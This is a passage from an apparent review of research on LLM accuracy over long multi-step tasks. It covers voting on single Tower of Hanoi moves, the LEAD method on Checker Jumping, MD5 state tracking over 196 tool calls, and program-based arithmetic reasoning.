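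The calculation assumes that mistakes on repeated attempts are independent. In a trial with 10,000 sampled moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong in both runs. Meyerson and colleagues discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were more likely to repeat the same mistake. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

Their most informative result for this dispute is that the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks. But when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote out whole solutions in the Apple experiment, it made more mistakes per move with eight disks than with five. The models and prompts differ, but the comparison suggests that individual moves are no harder with more disks, and that the extra mistakes come from making many moves in one answer. This is evidence against a critical number of disks at which the puzzle becomes too complex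 for a model to follow.

### Steps that voting cannot repair

Voting lowers accuracy when a model usually makes the same mistake. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time and an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, voting picks the right answer only 23 percent of the time. As the required lead grows, voting almost always succeeds if the model's accuracy is above 50 percent and almost always fails if it is below. A system that votes can therefore collapse abruptly even if the underlying model's accuracy changes smoothly.

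In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps of this kind in Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of coloured checkers swap places. They gave the model the method and asked for each step separately, much as Meyerson and colleagues did. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8 percent at every step. In Checker Jumping, it made almost no mistakes on most steps but failed more than half the time on a few once there were 12 checkers of each colour.

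Most of o4-mini's mistakes came from writing down the new position, not from choosing the move. On two of its hardest steps, it usually left a checker out of a long row of red ones. GPT-5.2 tended to add one to a long row of blue ones. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might help, but did not test this. The hard steps also differed considerably between models, so they do not depend on the puzzle alone.

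When each request contains only the current position, a later step cannot correct an earlier mistake. Pushkin and Abbé call this the "no-recovery bottleneck". Their method, LEAD, collects several independent predictions of the next step and accepts the answer if they all agree. Otherwise, the model predicts eight steps ahead from both the current position and the one before it. LEAD discards predictions that contradict the steps already taken and chooses among the rest by vote. Predicting ahead helps because a model may get a hard step right when it reaches that step from an earlier position.

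The table shows GPT-5.2's success rates at a low reasoning setting, over 50 runs for each size.

| Checkers of each colour | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 195 | 224 | 255 | 288 | 323 |
| Separate steps with voting | 20% | 100% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

For 17 checkers, Pushkin and Abbé had to increase the number of initial predictions to 70, because smaller groups often agreed on a wrong answer. Each solution then took about 43 million tokens, compared with 2 million for ordinary voting.

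The second-last row is hard to reconcile with any of the general explanations. Neither accumulated errors nor a critical complexity would make success rise from 20 to 100 percent as the puzzle gets larger, then fall to zero and recover. The result depends on whether a puzzle contains a step that the model consistently gets wrong. A test of only two or three sizes from this row could show a collapse, a recovery or no change.

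In the Apple experiment, the models' accuracy collapsed on the puzzle with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves to solve. But Pushkin and Abbé changed the model, the prompt and the number of steps per request, so comparing their results with Apple's cannot show which change mattered most.

### Keeping track over 196 calls

A task does not always need to be split into separate requests. MD5 is a standard procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit code, called a digest, through 64 rounds of arithmetic. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had gpt-oss-120b carry it out in one continuous conversation through 196 calls to simple tools. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to copy four 32-bit numbers from call to call in the right order, and a single wrong digit would have made the digest wrong.

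With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a digest were correct, or 62 percent. Another 71 runs produced none because the model looped, the model stopped early, or the researchers aborted the run during development. Counting all of these as failures would reduce the success rate to 20 percent. If mistakes were independent, these two success rates would correspond to error rates of about 0.25 and 0.8 percent per call.

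The model's success depended on whether its earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation. When the software removed that reasoning, the model typically failed within 12 to 24 calls. The point of failure moved by a factor of at least eight without a change to the model's weights. This is a problem for the view that the weights alone fix the limit, and for the view that each model has a fixed error rate per step.

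Some mistakes also followed a pattern. In seven long runs, the model skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, which it never did in a successful run. Pai and Xian then replaced the tools with a second copy of the model and used a vote among three answers to remove most of the arithmetic mistakes. Most failures still came from the copy that kept track of the numbers.

### Writing the calculation as a program

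Changing how a model writes its working can have a similar effect. Liu and Ran (2026), in *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, generated 2,000 word problems with numbers of three to six digits and two to six operations. They trained Qwen3 models either to work out the answer in words or to write a program in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, which a computer then ran. The slopes below are the percentage-point changes in accuracy for each added digit or operation.

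| Model size | Digits, in words | Digits, in Lean | Operations, in words | Operations, in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | −4.1 | −2.8 | −19.4 | −21.3 |
| 1.7 billion | −3.9 | −2.1 | −16.9 | −12.8 |
| 8 billion | −7.1 | +0.8 | −11.4 | −3.3 |

For the largest model, writing programs removed the effect of longer numbers on accuracy and most of the effect of extra operations. Python worked about as well as Lean. In a separate test with six-digit numbers, accuracy when reasoning in words fell from 69 percent at two operations to 11 percent at six, while accuracy with either programming language stayed at 86 percent or above. The smallest model could write valid code but often combined the operations wrongly. At four operations, 96 percent of its Lean programs ran, but only 44 percent gave the right answer.

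Liu and Ran warn that these slopes are misleading when accuracy is close to zero or 100 percent, so they left out five and six operations from the operation slopes. For example, on six-digit numbers with two to six operations, the smallest model without this training scored 32, 18, 5, 0 and 0 percent in words, and 53, 43, 20, 11 and 4 percent with Lean. Lean was better every time, but its slope over the whole range is −13 points per operation, compared with −8 in words. The slope in words is shallower only because accuracy reached zero at five operations and could not fall further.

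Unequal token limits also weaken the comparison. The main experiment allowed 256 tokens for answers in words and 384 for Lean, and the lower limit may have cut off some of the longest calculations.

### Why a moving threshold can still be real

A collapse can be a real phase transition even if its threshold moves. Water boils at 100°C at sea level and at about 70°C on top of Mount Everest, but boiling is a phase transition in both places. Zhang and colleagues' critical intervals already differed between models, so better scores from newer models do not contradict their account. The results on token limits and retained reasoning count against a stronger claim, that only a new architecture can move a model's limit, but those experiments did not use Zhang and colleagues' deduction problems.

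Systems that use solvers, programs or voting need to be assessed separately from models working alone. A million correct single moves do not show that GPT-4.1 mini could write out a ten-disk solution in one answer. A model could have a phase transition when it does a whole task alone, even if a larger system that uses it does not. Such systems can still help identify what fails, because researchers can take over one part of the work and check whether the drop remains. For this purpose, the steady error rate per Hanoi move and the model-specific hard steps in Checker Jumping are more informative than the higher scores.

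How far the drop moves would also help distinguish the explanations, because they predict different gains from the same reduction in errors. To test this, researchers would have to measure the error rate on short problems separately from the half-length on long ones. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* comes closest, but it does not separate the two measurements.

The experiments with Hanoi, Checker Jumping and MD5 all supplied the method, so the models only had to carry it out. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish such execution from insight, and expect that steps requiring insight may involve uncertainty that is harder to remove. In a deduction problem, the model has to choose which premises to combine, and several independent attempts may all make the same wrong choice.
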